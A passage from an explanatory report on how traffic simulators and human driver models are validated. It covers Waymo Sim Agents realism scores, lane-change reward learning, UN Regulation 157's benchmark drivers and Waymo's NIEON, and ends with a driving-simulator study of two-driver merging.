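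SMART-R1's total of 0.7858 put it first on the leaderboard when Pei and colleagues submitted it in 2025. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) still lists no model with a higher score. In that paper's comparison, a simulator that keeps every road user at a constant velocity scores 0.40, and the human recording scores 0.833. Even a perfect copy scores below 1, presumably because a car's speed and distances vary during the eight seconds, so no single value gets all the probability.

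The human figure may not be exactly comparable, because it comes from a 2024 paper and the scoring has changed since then. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, but this may not be exactly comparable either, because it comes from the 2024 version of the benchmark.

On this scale, the best learned simulators score much closer to the recordings than to constant-velocity traffic. The eight leading published entries that Pei and colleagues compare also have nearly identical scores, all between 0.781 and 0.786.

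### What a high realism score can hide

A simulator can score well and still have far too many collisions. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports collisions in 15.1% of scenes simulated by SMART, the token model on which SMART-R1 builds, compared with 5.2% of recorded scenes. Most of the recorded "collisions" are presumably errors in the measured positions or sizes of vehicles, since real crashes are so rare.

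The collision rate per road user was 0.56% in the recordings and 3.13% with SMART. If no recorded car crashes, an increase of this size lowers the collision likelihood from about 0.994 to 0.969. Since collisions have a weight of 0.25, the realism score falls by only about 0.006. That is more than the gap between the eight leading entries, but a developer who needs realistic crash rates is unlikely to accept more than five times the recorded collision rate in exchange for a score gain of that size.

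Cornelisse and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they scored their self-play models. A token model trained on 52 days of recordings scored 0.755 and self-play with a little recorded driving scored 0.725, but the token model collided more often. The score also covers speed, acceleration and distances, which the token model may well have matched better, so it is not necessarily wrong. But a developer can't tell from it which of the two drives more safely.

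Errors in the recordings can make safer driving score lower. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise makes the human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road. A simulated car that stays on the road gets a low likelihood because it does not match the recording. A manual check found such cases in about 6% of scenes. The organisers had said they intended to revise the scoring, but the main changes Pei and colleagues list for 2025 are a red-light measure and a filter on time to collision, neither of which addresses this problem.

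Wang and colleagues object to the recordings for a different reason. The vehicle that records a scene cannot see everything in it. If a car brakes for an obstacle hidden behind a lorry, the recording shows the braking but not the obstacle. A model trained on such recordings may learn to brake for no visible reason, and a score based on the same recordings may count this braking as realistic.

Their remedy, CRAFT, is a second network that rates each simulated car's possible next movements given the whole scene and makes unreasonable ones less likely. Applied to a refined version of SMART, it reduced the share of scenes with collisions from 15.7% to 10.8% and the share with traffic violations from 36.5% to 26.6%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang and colleagues attribute this fall to the model no longer copying behaviour that makes sense only with information missing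 from the recordings.

Their results suggest another cause, a loss of variety. With CRAFT, the simulated paths were on average closer to the recorded one (3.55 m away, compared with 3.88 m), but the closest path in each set was farther away (3.34 m, compared with 1.99 m). The closest path was therefore hardly better than the average one, so the simulated futures of a scene must have been much more alike. A simulator that produces nearly the same future every time should get a lower score, even if that future is safe. Over the whole dataset, though, simulated speeds matched the recordings slightly better with CRAFT, so Wang and colleagues may be partly right.

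High scores need extra care when a system trains on the score itself, as SMART-R1 and *RLFTSim* do. A measure can mislead when nobody looks at the driving behind it, as happened with Lu and colleagues' traffic model, which lets users request slower driving, for example. By their measure, an early version responded to this request six times as strongly as the final one, but only because 76% of the cars had practically stopped. Lu and colleagues now also check how many cars stall and how fast the rest are going.

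### Checking the manoeuvre first

The validation workflow of Siebinga and colleagues, which checks the manoeuvre before its details, has three steps:

1. Choose recordings, preferably of drivers who did not know about them, and select all scenes with the relevant manoeuvre. Selecting scenes by details such as speed would remove variety that the model has to cope with.
2. Check which manoeuvre the model carries out, and set aside the cases where it does something people do not do, such as driving off the road.
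3. In the remaining cases, compare timing and safety margins with those of people, separately for each manoeuvre.

They tried the workflow on the reward-learning model with four handwritten features copied from an existing controller. From 57 highD recordings, they extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model has no feature for that rule.

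For each lane change, an algorithm tried to find the weights that best explained what the driver did. It failed in 2,302 cases. In 97% of these, it seemed to be trying to reward the driver for departing from their preferred speed, which the researchers had set to the highest speed in that driver's recording. They then put each of the 3,279 successfully fitted drivers back into the scene it came from:

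| What the modelled driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human did | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If the failed fits count as failures, the model reproduced only 24% of the lane changes, even though each modelled driver was tested in the scene used to fit it and was given the future paths of all the neighbouring vehicles.

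However, the human changed lane in every test scene, so a model that changed lane at every opportunity would have scored 100%. To test whether a model changes lane only when a human would, researchers also need scenes in which the human stayed in lane.

When the modelled drivers did change lane, they did so later than people do. As they crossed the line, their inverse time to collision averaged 0.47 per second (equivalent to about 2.1 seconds to collision), compared with 0.19 per second (about 5.3 seconds) for people. The modelled drivers also had a shorter time gap to the car in front, 0.85 seconds instead of 1.05. Those that stayed in their lane tended to tailgate, whereas people's gaps drift back and forth around a preferred value.

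### How much does the 0.2-second horizon explain?

The model planned only five video frames ahead, which is 0.2 seconds at highD's 25 frames per second. Siebinga and colleagues limited sideways acceleration to 1.63 m/s², so a car on a straight course can move only about 3 cm sideways in that time. The modelled driver therefore never compares being in the left lane with staying in the right one. It changes lane only if each step to the left looks worthwhile by itself.

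Siebinga and colleagues accept that the short horizon explains some failures. One of their examples is a driver who squeezes into a slow, crowded left lane to pass a lorry farther ahead. The benefit comes only after many seconds, so no choice of weights would make the model change lanes there.

However, Siebinga and colleagues blame many of the collisions on the collision feature, a zone of fixed size around each vehicle. People changing lanes often enter the zone of a car in the left lane, and the algorithm can fit this behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight. The modelled driver then has little reason to avoid other cars, so it stays in its lane and runs into the car ahead. They argue that more data would not solve this, and that the feature should depend on time to collision instead of distance.

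This diagnosis is plausible, but the horizon may also have caused some of the low weights. To fit the weights, the algorithm also cut each recording into 0.2-second pieces. Within one piece, a driver moving towards a busy left lane seems to accept more danger for no benefit, because the benefit comes seconds later. With a longer horizon, the algorithm could attribute the same move to the time the driver saves rather than to a lack of concern about collisions.

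These results do not show how much each cause contributed, because Siebinga and colleagues did not test a longer horizon. If they repeated the fit with the same features and a horizon of several seconds, and the modelled drivers still collided as often, that would support their diagnosis. The case study shows that this version of the model fails, but it is much weaker evidence about reward learning in general.

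### Realistic traffic and useful traffic

Developers also use driver models to train automated vehicles, which learn by trial and error among simulated cars. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues at Monash University (2026) tested whether the most realistic driver model is also the best for training. They compared eight models: three rule-based models and three neural networks, all fitted to highD, and two models that chose accelerations at random.

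The table's last column gives the average difference between the human and simulated distributions of speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and relative speed. Zero means a perfect match.

| Model | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road | Difference from human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps (rule-based) | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß (rule-based) | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
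| Simple network (MLP) | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Network with several possible actions (MDN) | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Network with memory and attention | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Random, with more sideways movement | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

By this measure, the simple network was the most human-like of the eight, although its crash rate was 63%. Even the drivers that accelerated at random were closer to people than the IDM. One reason may be that the measure scores each quantity separately. Speeds of 35 m/s and gaps of 8 m may both occur in the recordings, but rarely together, and a model that often combines them can still match both distributions.

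The table shows that a model can closely match the speeds and gaps in everyday driving data and still crash often. The high crash rates do not show that learned models are bad in general, because these networks were fairly small and the token models in the Waymo challenge have far fewer collisions.

Jiang and colleagues then trained an automated driver among cars controlled by each model and tested it among all eight kinds of car. For each realism measure, they worked out how much performance a developer would lose by choosing the training model that the measure ranked highest:

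```
regret = (best reward − reward with the chosen model) / (best reward − worst reward)
```

A regret of 0 means the measure picked the best training model, and 1 means it picked the worst. The measure in the table had a regret of 0.00, so the simple network it picked was the best training partner, or very nearly so, despite its many crashes. But when Jiang and colleagues repeated the study with a robot that takes objects from a person's hand, the same kind of measure had a regret of 1.00.

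The results of other measures depended on technical settings. For example, the Fréchet distance compares the distributions of real and simulated paths after a neural network has summarised each path in a few numbers. In the driving task, its regret ranged from 0.00 to 0.85 as the researchers varied the size of that network. No measure was reliable for choosing a good training model across both tasks and all settings.

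Training among the same kind of cars as in the test was not always best either. When tested among IDM cars, the automated driver trained with IDM cars earned an average reward of 26.9, less than those trained with either of the other rule-based models or any of the three networks. Jiang and colleagues suspect that an automated driver learns to cope with difficult situations by training among cars that sometimes behave badly. Training with completely random cars worked poorly, so the bad behaviour apparently needs some structure.

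These results are weak evidence of how the automated drivers would perform among people. The test cars were also models, and five of the eight kinds crashed often or drove at random, so an automated driver that had learned to dodge erratic cars would get a high average in this test. The finding that a more realistic model is not always more useful is more convincing than the ranking of the training models.

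### How accurate does a model need to be?

Markkula and Dogar argue that a model needs to be most accurate in the aspects of behaviour that matter most to the success of an interaction. They compare two household robots. One makes tea with a person, who has to understand quickly what the robot is about to do. A model of how people interpret the robot's movements helps with this task, while a model of people's arm movements would make no difference. The other robot hands over dishes, and for that task people's arm movements are crucial.

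The consequences of a mistake also matter. Markkula and Dogar distinguish between what people prefer to do and what they are able to do. A household robot that relies on a poor model may annoy people by pushing them outside their preferred behaviour, while an automated car that relies on one may require another driver to brake harder or react faster than is possible.

Markkula and Dogar suggest finding out which aspects matter by removing assumptions or abilities from a model and checking whether interactions turn out differently. For instance, a researcher could simulate merging traffic with and without drivers who respond to indicators. If the number of conflicts and the time lost stayed the same, the model could omit this response for that purpose. If they changed a lot, the researcher would need to model the response carefully and test it separately, instead of relying on an average over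 all behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues' findings fit this argument, since a measure that worked for driving failed for handing over objects. They also suggest that the argument applies differently to training, because a training partner can be useful by behaving worse than people do, while a model that predicts other drivers must be accurate.

The automated car in Mountain View mainly needed to predict whether the bus would give way. If the car had misjudged the bus's speed by 0.5 m/s, its prediction would have been 1.5 m out after three seconds, which would matter only if the gap was very tight. If the bus had braked at 2 m/s², it would have been 9 m farther back after three seconds than if it had kept its speed. A model could be wrong every time about whether buses will give way and still have a low average error, because buses spend most of their time just driving along.

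## What do near-crashes reveal that everyday driving does not?

In a near-crash, someone avoids a collision only by braking or swerving hard. Everyday recordings such as highD contain very few near-crashes, so a modelled driver who never reacted to cars cutting in would match most of the data but crash when a car cut in closely.

Such errors matter in law because UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to reduce risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. These systems can drive a car along a motorway at up to 130 km/h.

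### Two model drivers in one regulation

An annex to the regulation (2023 text, UN Economic Commission for Europe, UNECE) describes three dangerous situations on a motorway: another car cuts in, the car ahead pulls out and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the car ahead brakes hard. To find out whether a crash is preventable, a tester simulates a competent and careful driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the automated system should avoid it too. The annex offers two driver models as guidance, both of which can only brake, and gives no rule for choosing between them when they disagree.

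The first is the competent and careful driver model (CCDM). When another car cuts in, it works in three steps:

1. The modelled driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. After these 1.15 seconds, the driver brakes if the TTC is below 2 seconds, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds.

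The delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose both cars are 1.8 m wide and start in the middle of neighbouring lanes 3.5 m wide:

| Sideways speed | Distance moved in 1.15 s | Where the other car is when braking can start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.58 m | 0.1 m over the line, with 1.5 seconds left before it enters the driver's path |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.7 m | 1.25 m over the line, already 0.4 m into the driver's path |

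The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) scales its braking to the predicted danger. It first checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the driver, and whether it could get across before the driver has passed it:

```
sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + both car lengths) / closing speed + 0.1
```

If so, the model compares the gap ahead with two distances, where v is the driver's speed and u is the other car's:

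```
safe   = 0.75·v + v²/(2·4) − u²/(2·7) + 2
unsafe = 0.75·v + v²/(2·6) − u²/(2·7)
```

Both formulas assume that the other car suddenly brakes at 7 m/s² and that the driver takes 0.75 seconds to respond. At the safe distance, the driver could stop in time with comfortable braking of 4 m/s². At the unsafe distance, stopping in time would take 6 m/s², the hardest braking the model allows. Between these distances, the driver's braking rises from zero to 4 m/s² as the gap shrinks. A separate score for imminent collisions can raise it to 6 m/s².

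The FSM and the CCDM can behave very differently. If the driver is doing 30 m/s and a car 70 m ahead in the next lane is doing 25 m/s, the safe distance is 92 m and the unsafe distance is 53 m, so the FSM brakes at about 2.5 m/s² if the other car drifts towards the driver. The TTC is still 14 seconds, and the CCDM would not brake until the gap was below 10 m. If the cars are 4.5 m long and 1.7 m apart sideways, a drift of just over 0.1 m/s is enough to pass the FSM's first check. At that rate of drift, the other car would need nearly eight seconds to reach the line, and it might only be wandering in its lane.

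For some cut-ins, Regulation 157 also has a binding formula. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the line, the TTC is longer than this:

```
closing speed / (2·6) + 0.35
```

The formula applies if the other car keeps its forward speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. It describes a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m.

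The CCDM would fail this requirement in the faster cut-in from the table. If the gap is 12 m when the tyre reaches that point, the CCDM starts braking 0.63 seconds later with 5.7 m left, but it needs about 9.5 m to avoid a crash. A manufacturer presumably could not use the CCDM to excuse that crash. The driver models matter more in situations the formula doesn't cover, such as a car that brakes while cutting in.

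### Why the developers chose these rules

The CCDM, from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA), divides a driver's response into perception, decision and reaction. According to the annex, the model's values reflect attentive drivers in cars with driver assistance. The regulation gives no sources for these values, although JAMA has published some background. A model with a few fixed numbers is easy for a regulator to apply and gives everyone who runs it the same result.

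The FSM's developers wanted to represent defensive driving. According to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), the model's driver brakes comfortably early on to avoid braking harshly later. This is a reasonable idea of careful driving, since good drivers ease off when a situation looks like it might become dangerous.

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, applied both models to everyday motorway driving from highD and found that the FSM often braked for cars in the next lane that never crossed the line. This kind of error is easy to find in everyday driving, where a great many cars drift a little but stay in their lanes. Late reactions are much harder to detect, because a driver who brakes half a second late in ordinary traffic usually has plenty of room.

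### Replaying 38 near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on cut-in near-crashes from SHRP2. They used counterfactual simulation, replacing each human reaction with a model's, as Svärd and colleagues had done for rear-end events.

The researchers first reconstructed the other car's path by manually marking its position in front-camera video, and corrected the distances with radar where they could. They took the human driver's reaction to begin when the driver's car reached a deceleration of 0.2 m/s². From that moment, they kept that car's speed constant, as if the driver had done nothing, until the model called for braking. The other car followed its reconstructed path.

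| | Human drivers | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The CCDM braked in 34 events, later than the human in 27 of them. It did not brake in the other four, and none of those ended in a crash. The FSM braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events.

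In all three of the CCDM's crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. This is expected from the worked example, since a fixed delay matters most when the other car crosses quickly. Olleja and colleagues also attribute the crashes to the trigger, which uses only the other car's position in its lane. Most of the human drivers braked before the other car reached the line, so they must have used an earlier cue, perhaps its sideways speed.

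The FSM's early braking seems to have a different cause. The other car was typically in about the same sideways position when the FSM braked as when the human did, although the FSM braked 0.7 seconds earlier. Olleja and colleagues infer that small sideways movements before the real lane change triggered the early braking. In five events the FSM braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

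### How fair is the comparison?

The human drivers have a perfect record partly because the researchers chose only events that did not end in a crash. Suppose attentive drivers avoid a crash in nine out of ten cut-ins of a certain kind. If researchers replay only the successes with a model that has the same mixture of quick and slow reactions, the model will still crash in about one replay in ten. A few crashes therefore do not prove that a model is worse than people.

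This effect is probably small here, because only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. But the 38 events were more critical than most of the 685, so the overall crash rate may understate the role of luck. The crash rates are also uncertain, because only 24 events needed a reaction. Three crashes in 24 events is a rate of 13%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. The FSM had no crashes, which would not be very surprising even if its true rate were 10%. The differences in braking time are stronger evidence, since they appear in most of the events.

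Whether the drivers were "competent and careful" is harder to establish. The selection affected the sample in several ways:

| Feature of the sample | Likely effect on the drivers included |
|---|---|
| SHRP2 found near-crashes mainly by looking for hard braking or swerving | Leaves out careful drivers who slowed early, but also inattentive ones who never noticed and were lucky |
| Researchers removed the least critical events | Probably favours riskier drivers |
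| Researchers removed events in which distraction played a part | Favours safer drivers |
| 66% of the drivers were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed US drivers | Favours less experienced drivers |

Olleja and colleagues think the drivers were about average, or slightly less safe than average. If they are right, a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than these drivers did. This strengthens the case against the CCDM, which braked later than they did, but weakens the case against the FSM, because some of its early braking may be what a careful driver would do. The better evidence that the FSM is oversensitive comes from the highD dataset, where it braked for cars that never left their lanes. Near-crashes cannot show how often a model brakes unnecessarily, because every event in the sample contains a real threat.

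The study also covers only part of what the regulation requires. It includes no events in which the car ahead brakes or pulls out. It leaves out drivers who steered away, because neither model can steer.

### What a late or early benchmark does to approval

If a benchmark model brakes too late, regulators may class a crash as unpreventable even though an attentive driver would have avoided it. For other road users, this error is more serious than braking too early, because an automated car could have that crash and still meet the human standard.

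A model that brakes too early can hold automated cars to a higher standard than a competent human could meet. In an example from Olleja and colleagues, a car drifts slightly towards the next lane, stays in its own lane for a second or two, and then suddenly cuts in. A person would probably ignore the first drift and might be unable to avoid the crash. The FSM would slow at the first drift and might avoid it. Regulators would then class the crash as preventable and require the automated car to avoid it.

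A stricter standard is not dangerous in itself, and a regulator might want one. But if a manufacturer passes the test by copying the FSM's behaviour, its cars may brake whenever a neighbouring vehicle drifts, which would annoy passengers and could surprise the driver behind. Olleja and colleagues therefore want researchers to check when a benchmark model brakes as well as whether it crashes.

They suggest that future models account for urgency, for instance by using the time the other car needs to enter the driver's path. They also suggest basing reactions on comfort zones, the margins below which drivers start to feel uneasy. Researchers would have to measure these margins in experiments for each kind of conflict. They recommend considering Waymo's NIEON model as well.

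### NIEON, Waymo's attentive driver

NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") represents a driver who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. This driver's response time depends on how quickly a situation departs from what they expected.

In a laboratory, a researcher can measure response time from the moment a light comes on, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no such moment. A car that cuts in may drift a little, then more, so that the driver's intention becomes clear only gradually. In NIEON, response time is therefore measured from the first surprising evidence, and the evidence then accumulates as looming does in the braking model. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), this makes response times short when the surprise is sudden and longer when it develops slowly.

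Waymo's researchers fitted the model to recordings of crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the road ahead. For each type of conflict, they defined what the driver expects at first and comes to believe instead. In each recording, they marked by hand when the surprising evidence began and when it was complete. The time between these two points is called the ramp-up time, and a statistical model uses it to predict the driver's response time.

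The cut-ins from the earlier table show how this differs from a fixed delay. Suppose the surprise begins when the other car is 0.375 m off centre and is complete when the car reaches the line, after moving another 0.475 m. Suppose also that the response time is 0.4 seconds plus 80% of the ramp-up time (these figures are invented).

| Sideways speed | Ramp-up time | Response time | Response time in the CCDM |
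|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.95 s | 1.16 s | 1.15 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.32 s | 0.65 s | 1.15 s |

In the faster cut-in, this driver would start braking while the other car was still 0.35 m outside the driver's path.

NIEON then simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and uses the response with the best outcome. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that this gives NIEON an advantage over people, who have to choose a direction without knowing the outcome.

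NIEON is less demanding in other respects. It uses a single typical response time for each situation, so some attentive drivers would react faster. Its braking also builds up at a fixed rate, reaching 8.3 m/s² in under 0.3 seconds, although real drivers brake more sharply in more urgent situations. Researchers must also use judgement to mark the start and end of a surprise by hand, and marking the start 0.3 seconds later will change the modelled driver's reaction. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* offers computed measures of surprise that might reduce this problem.

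### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's automated driver with NIEON in simulations of real fatal crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. In each simulation, Waymo then replaced one of the people involved with its automated driver.

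The comparison with NIEON used only cases in which another road user did something unexpected and Waymo's car had to respond. There were 39 of these. In three, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, which could do nothing about it. In 20, Waymo's car avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving:

| | Waymo's automated driver | NIEON |
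|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

All six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to react before impact. Waymo's automated driver avoided two of the six and had a lower risk of serious injury in all of them, mainly because it responded earlier. A difference of two crashes is too small to prove much, but the lower injury risk in all six is stronger evidence. Scanlon and colleagues published the same figures through the engineering society SAE in 2026.

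The company being assessed built the benchmark, the automated driver and the simulator, and it employed all four researchers. As precautions, the researchers used outside reconstructions and gave the simulated car's computers unusually long processing delays, which made its task harder. But outsiders would need the fitted response times and the definitions for each type of conflict to repeat the comparison, and the study was not meant to give a full technical description of NIEON.

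Scanlon and colleagues tested Waymo's car against NIEON but did not check whether attentive drivers would have reacted when NIEON did in these 16 conflicts. The original drivers would be a poor guide, since police reported that many of those in the fatal crashes were impaired. Near-crashes with attentive drivers are better for this check, as long as they were not used to fit the model. Olleja and colleagues' method would work, but they applied it only to the two UN models.

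NIEON also measures only the response to a conflict that already exists. It starts with the speed and position of Waymo's car when the emergency begins, so it benefits if that car was already being driven cautiously. But in one case, Waymo's car was travelling at the speed limit and the original human driver had been just below it, so NIEON hit the other vehicle slightly harder than the human had.

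In Mountain View, Google's car made the unexpected move and the bus driver had to respond. A comparison with NIEON tests only how a car responds to other people's unexpected moves, so it would not have revealed the car's mistake. Waymo therefore uses NIEON as one test among several. Kusano and colleagues require the automated driver to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, but not in every scenario. They do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results do not estimate the crash rate.

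### The human standard in 2026

A UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, will apply in countries that have signed the underlying agreement and have not opted out.

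The draft global regulation that a UN working party approved in January sets much the same human standard as Regulation 157. It requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*). But the draft relies on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It sets no single performance threshold, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley.

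The rules do not require manufacturers to use a particular driver model either. Proposed wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the idea, and could use a reference driver, an approach based on behaviour, or both, with no approach presumed better than another. The UK made a similar proposal on 31 May 2026, in which it also asked manufacturers to allow for national differences.

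In the EU, Regulation 157 covers automated cars that still need a driver, and a separate EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act, too, does not specify how to model such a driver.

This flexibility has advantages, because a regulation that names a model can keep a faulty one in force for years, and no model yet covers every kind of conflict a robotaxi may meet in a city. But Olleja and colleagues could find the faults in the CCDM and the FSM only because the regulation prints their formulas and values and anyone can download the code. If each manufacturer supplies its own reference driver, approval authorities will have to check it themselves or insist that the manufacturer publish enough for others to do so. Authorities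 could ask to see the model replayed on near-crashes that its developers did not use to fit it, which would reveal late reactions, and on everyday driving, which would reveal needless ones.

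## What does testing with people in a driving simulator add?

In a driving simulator, researchers can put many people in the position of the bus driver in the Mountain View crash, change only the speed of Google's car, and see who gives way. They can't rerun the crash itself to find out whether the bus driver would have braked if the car had pulled out more briskly.

Researchers run such human-in-the-loop simulations for three purposes. Some study how people respond to events too dangerous to stage on a road, such as the oncoming cars and junction conflicts that Schumann and colleagues used to test their collision model. Others link two simulators so that two people can respond to each other, and use the results to test a model of both drivers. Others have a driver model control one car and ask a person in another how human its driving seems.

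Recordings of real traffic are a poor substitute for simulator tests with people. No two conflicts on a real road begin with exactly the same speeds and distances. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) point out in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* that cameras above a road capture only positions, so researchers have to reconstruct speeds and accelerations and cannot see directly how drivers used the pedals. Recorded drivers also cannot react to what a model does.

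### Two people and one merge point

Siebinga and colleagues seated nine pairs of people in one room, hidden from each other and wearing noise-cancelling headphones. Each person saw two cars from above, on roads that joined after 100 m, and controlled the speed of one with pedals. The cars steered themselves. For the first 50 m the cars were in a tunnel, where the drivers could watch but not control them. Neither driver had right of way. The researchers asked both to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision. If they collided, they had to wait 20 seconds.

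Each pair faced 11 combinations of starting position and speed, ten times each, which gave 990 merges. In every one, the cars would have collided if neither driver had reacted. (Mohammad and colleagues appear to have used the same recordings to test language models.)

The researchers then fitted a formula for who goes first. It uses the speed difference and the projected lead, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. These are its predictions without a small left–right bias that was not statistically significant:

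| Driver's projected lead | Driver's speed compared with the other car | Chance of going first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | The same | 99% |
| 4 m | 0.8 m/s faster | 87% |
| None | The same | 50% |
| None | 0.8 m/s faster | 6% |

The cars' positions on the approach explain the surprising result in the last row. If two cars would reach the merge point together, the faster one is farther away, so its driver sees the other car in front and usually lets it go first.

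In five of the ten combinations where one driver had some advantage, the same driver went first in every merge that did not end in a collision. Siebinga and colleagues therefore warn against attributing too much of the behaviour in recordings to personality. An earlier study of real merges had labelled drivers "rude" if they overtook the merging car and "courteous" if they slowed down for it, but many of the "rude" drivers may simply have been ahead. The experiment probably understates the role of personality, though, because the researchers deliberately left out most of the near-even situations, where individual differences should matter most.

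The pedal data showed that drivers usually picked an acceleration, held it for a while and then switched abruptly to another, a pattern that is often hard to see in recordings from above. Graphs of their speed therefore look like a series of triangles. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers do not constantly search for the best acceleration, although many models assume they do. Drivers seem to satisfice, keeping a plan until it is no longer good enough. They might still be optimising, however, by looking for the best plan at each switch and then sticking to it.

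In most merges, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they gained control, so they already agreed on who should go first. They may have been able to agree just by watching the cars in the tunnel, but each pair merged 110 times, so the drivers may also have learned each other's habits.

### A model of both drivers

*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* presents a model to explain how two drivers behave when they merge. Each modelled driver has a plan for the next few seconds and a belief about where the other car will be. The drivers communicate only through the movements of their cars. When one driver brakes, the other driver's belief changes, and so does how risky their own plan seems to them.

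A later version of the model calculates the belief as follows:

```
expected position = y + v·t + ½·a·t²
uncertainty (standard deviation) = ½·a_c·t²
```

Here y, v and a are the other car's position, speed and acceleration as the driver perceives them, t is the time ahead, and a_c is the largest acceleration the driver normally expects. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap.

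Suppose the other car is doing 10 m/s and a_c is 1 m/s². The driver expects it to be 30 m farther on in three seconds, with a standard deviation of 4.5 m. If the driver plans to be at 33 m by then and both cars are 4.5 m long, they will overlap if the other car ends up between 28.5 and 37.5 m. The probability of an overlap is 58%. If the other driver now brakes at 1 m/s², the expected position falls back to 25.5 m and the probability drops to 25%. These figures use a single bell curve, whereas the model combines a narrow curve and a wide one so that drivers keep some distance even when a collision is unlikely.

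In the model, a driver makes a new plan when the risk exceeds a personal threshold. In one pair, the fitted thresholds were 0.635 for the left driver and 0.493 for the right, so at a risk of 0.58 only the right driver would act. This matches the experiment, where the left driver hardly ever changed speed. The model also raises or lowers both thresholds depending on the situation, because the driver behind usually has more reason to act. Once the risk has stayed below a second, lower threshold for a while, the driver replans and returns to normal driving.

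The researchers simulated all 990 merges. The model collided in 29, compared with 28 for people, and left an average gap of 4.8 m in the other merges, compared with 4.5 m for people. Mohammad and colleagues give a human average of 3.85 m, so they probably measured the gap differently. The model also reproduced the triangular speed patterns, the effects of position and speed on who went first, and the way some drivers left it to the other driver to avoid a collision.

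The model was less accurate about individual merges. Its average gaps for particular pairs of drivers and starting conditions correlated only weakly with the human averages. Occasionally both modelled drivers misread each other and braked until one car stopped completely. The human drivers also misread each other, but none of them stopped.

These results show that the mechanism can produce human-like merging, but they don't test its predictions on new drivers, because the researchers fitted each driver's thresholds to the same merges they used for the comparison. The triangular speed patterns are not independent evidence either. *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (Siebinga, 2024), a doctoral thesis on this work, presents the experiment first and then a model that uses the control pattern found in it. A stronger test would be to fit the model to some of each pair's merges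 and predict the others, or to predict how two people from different pairs would merge with each other.

### From a screen to the motorway

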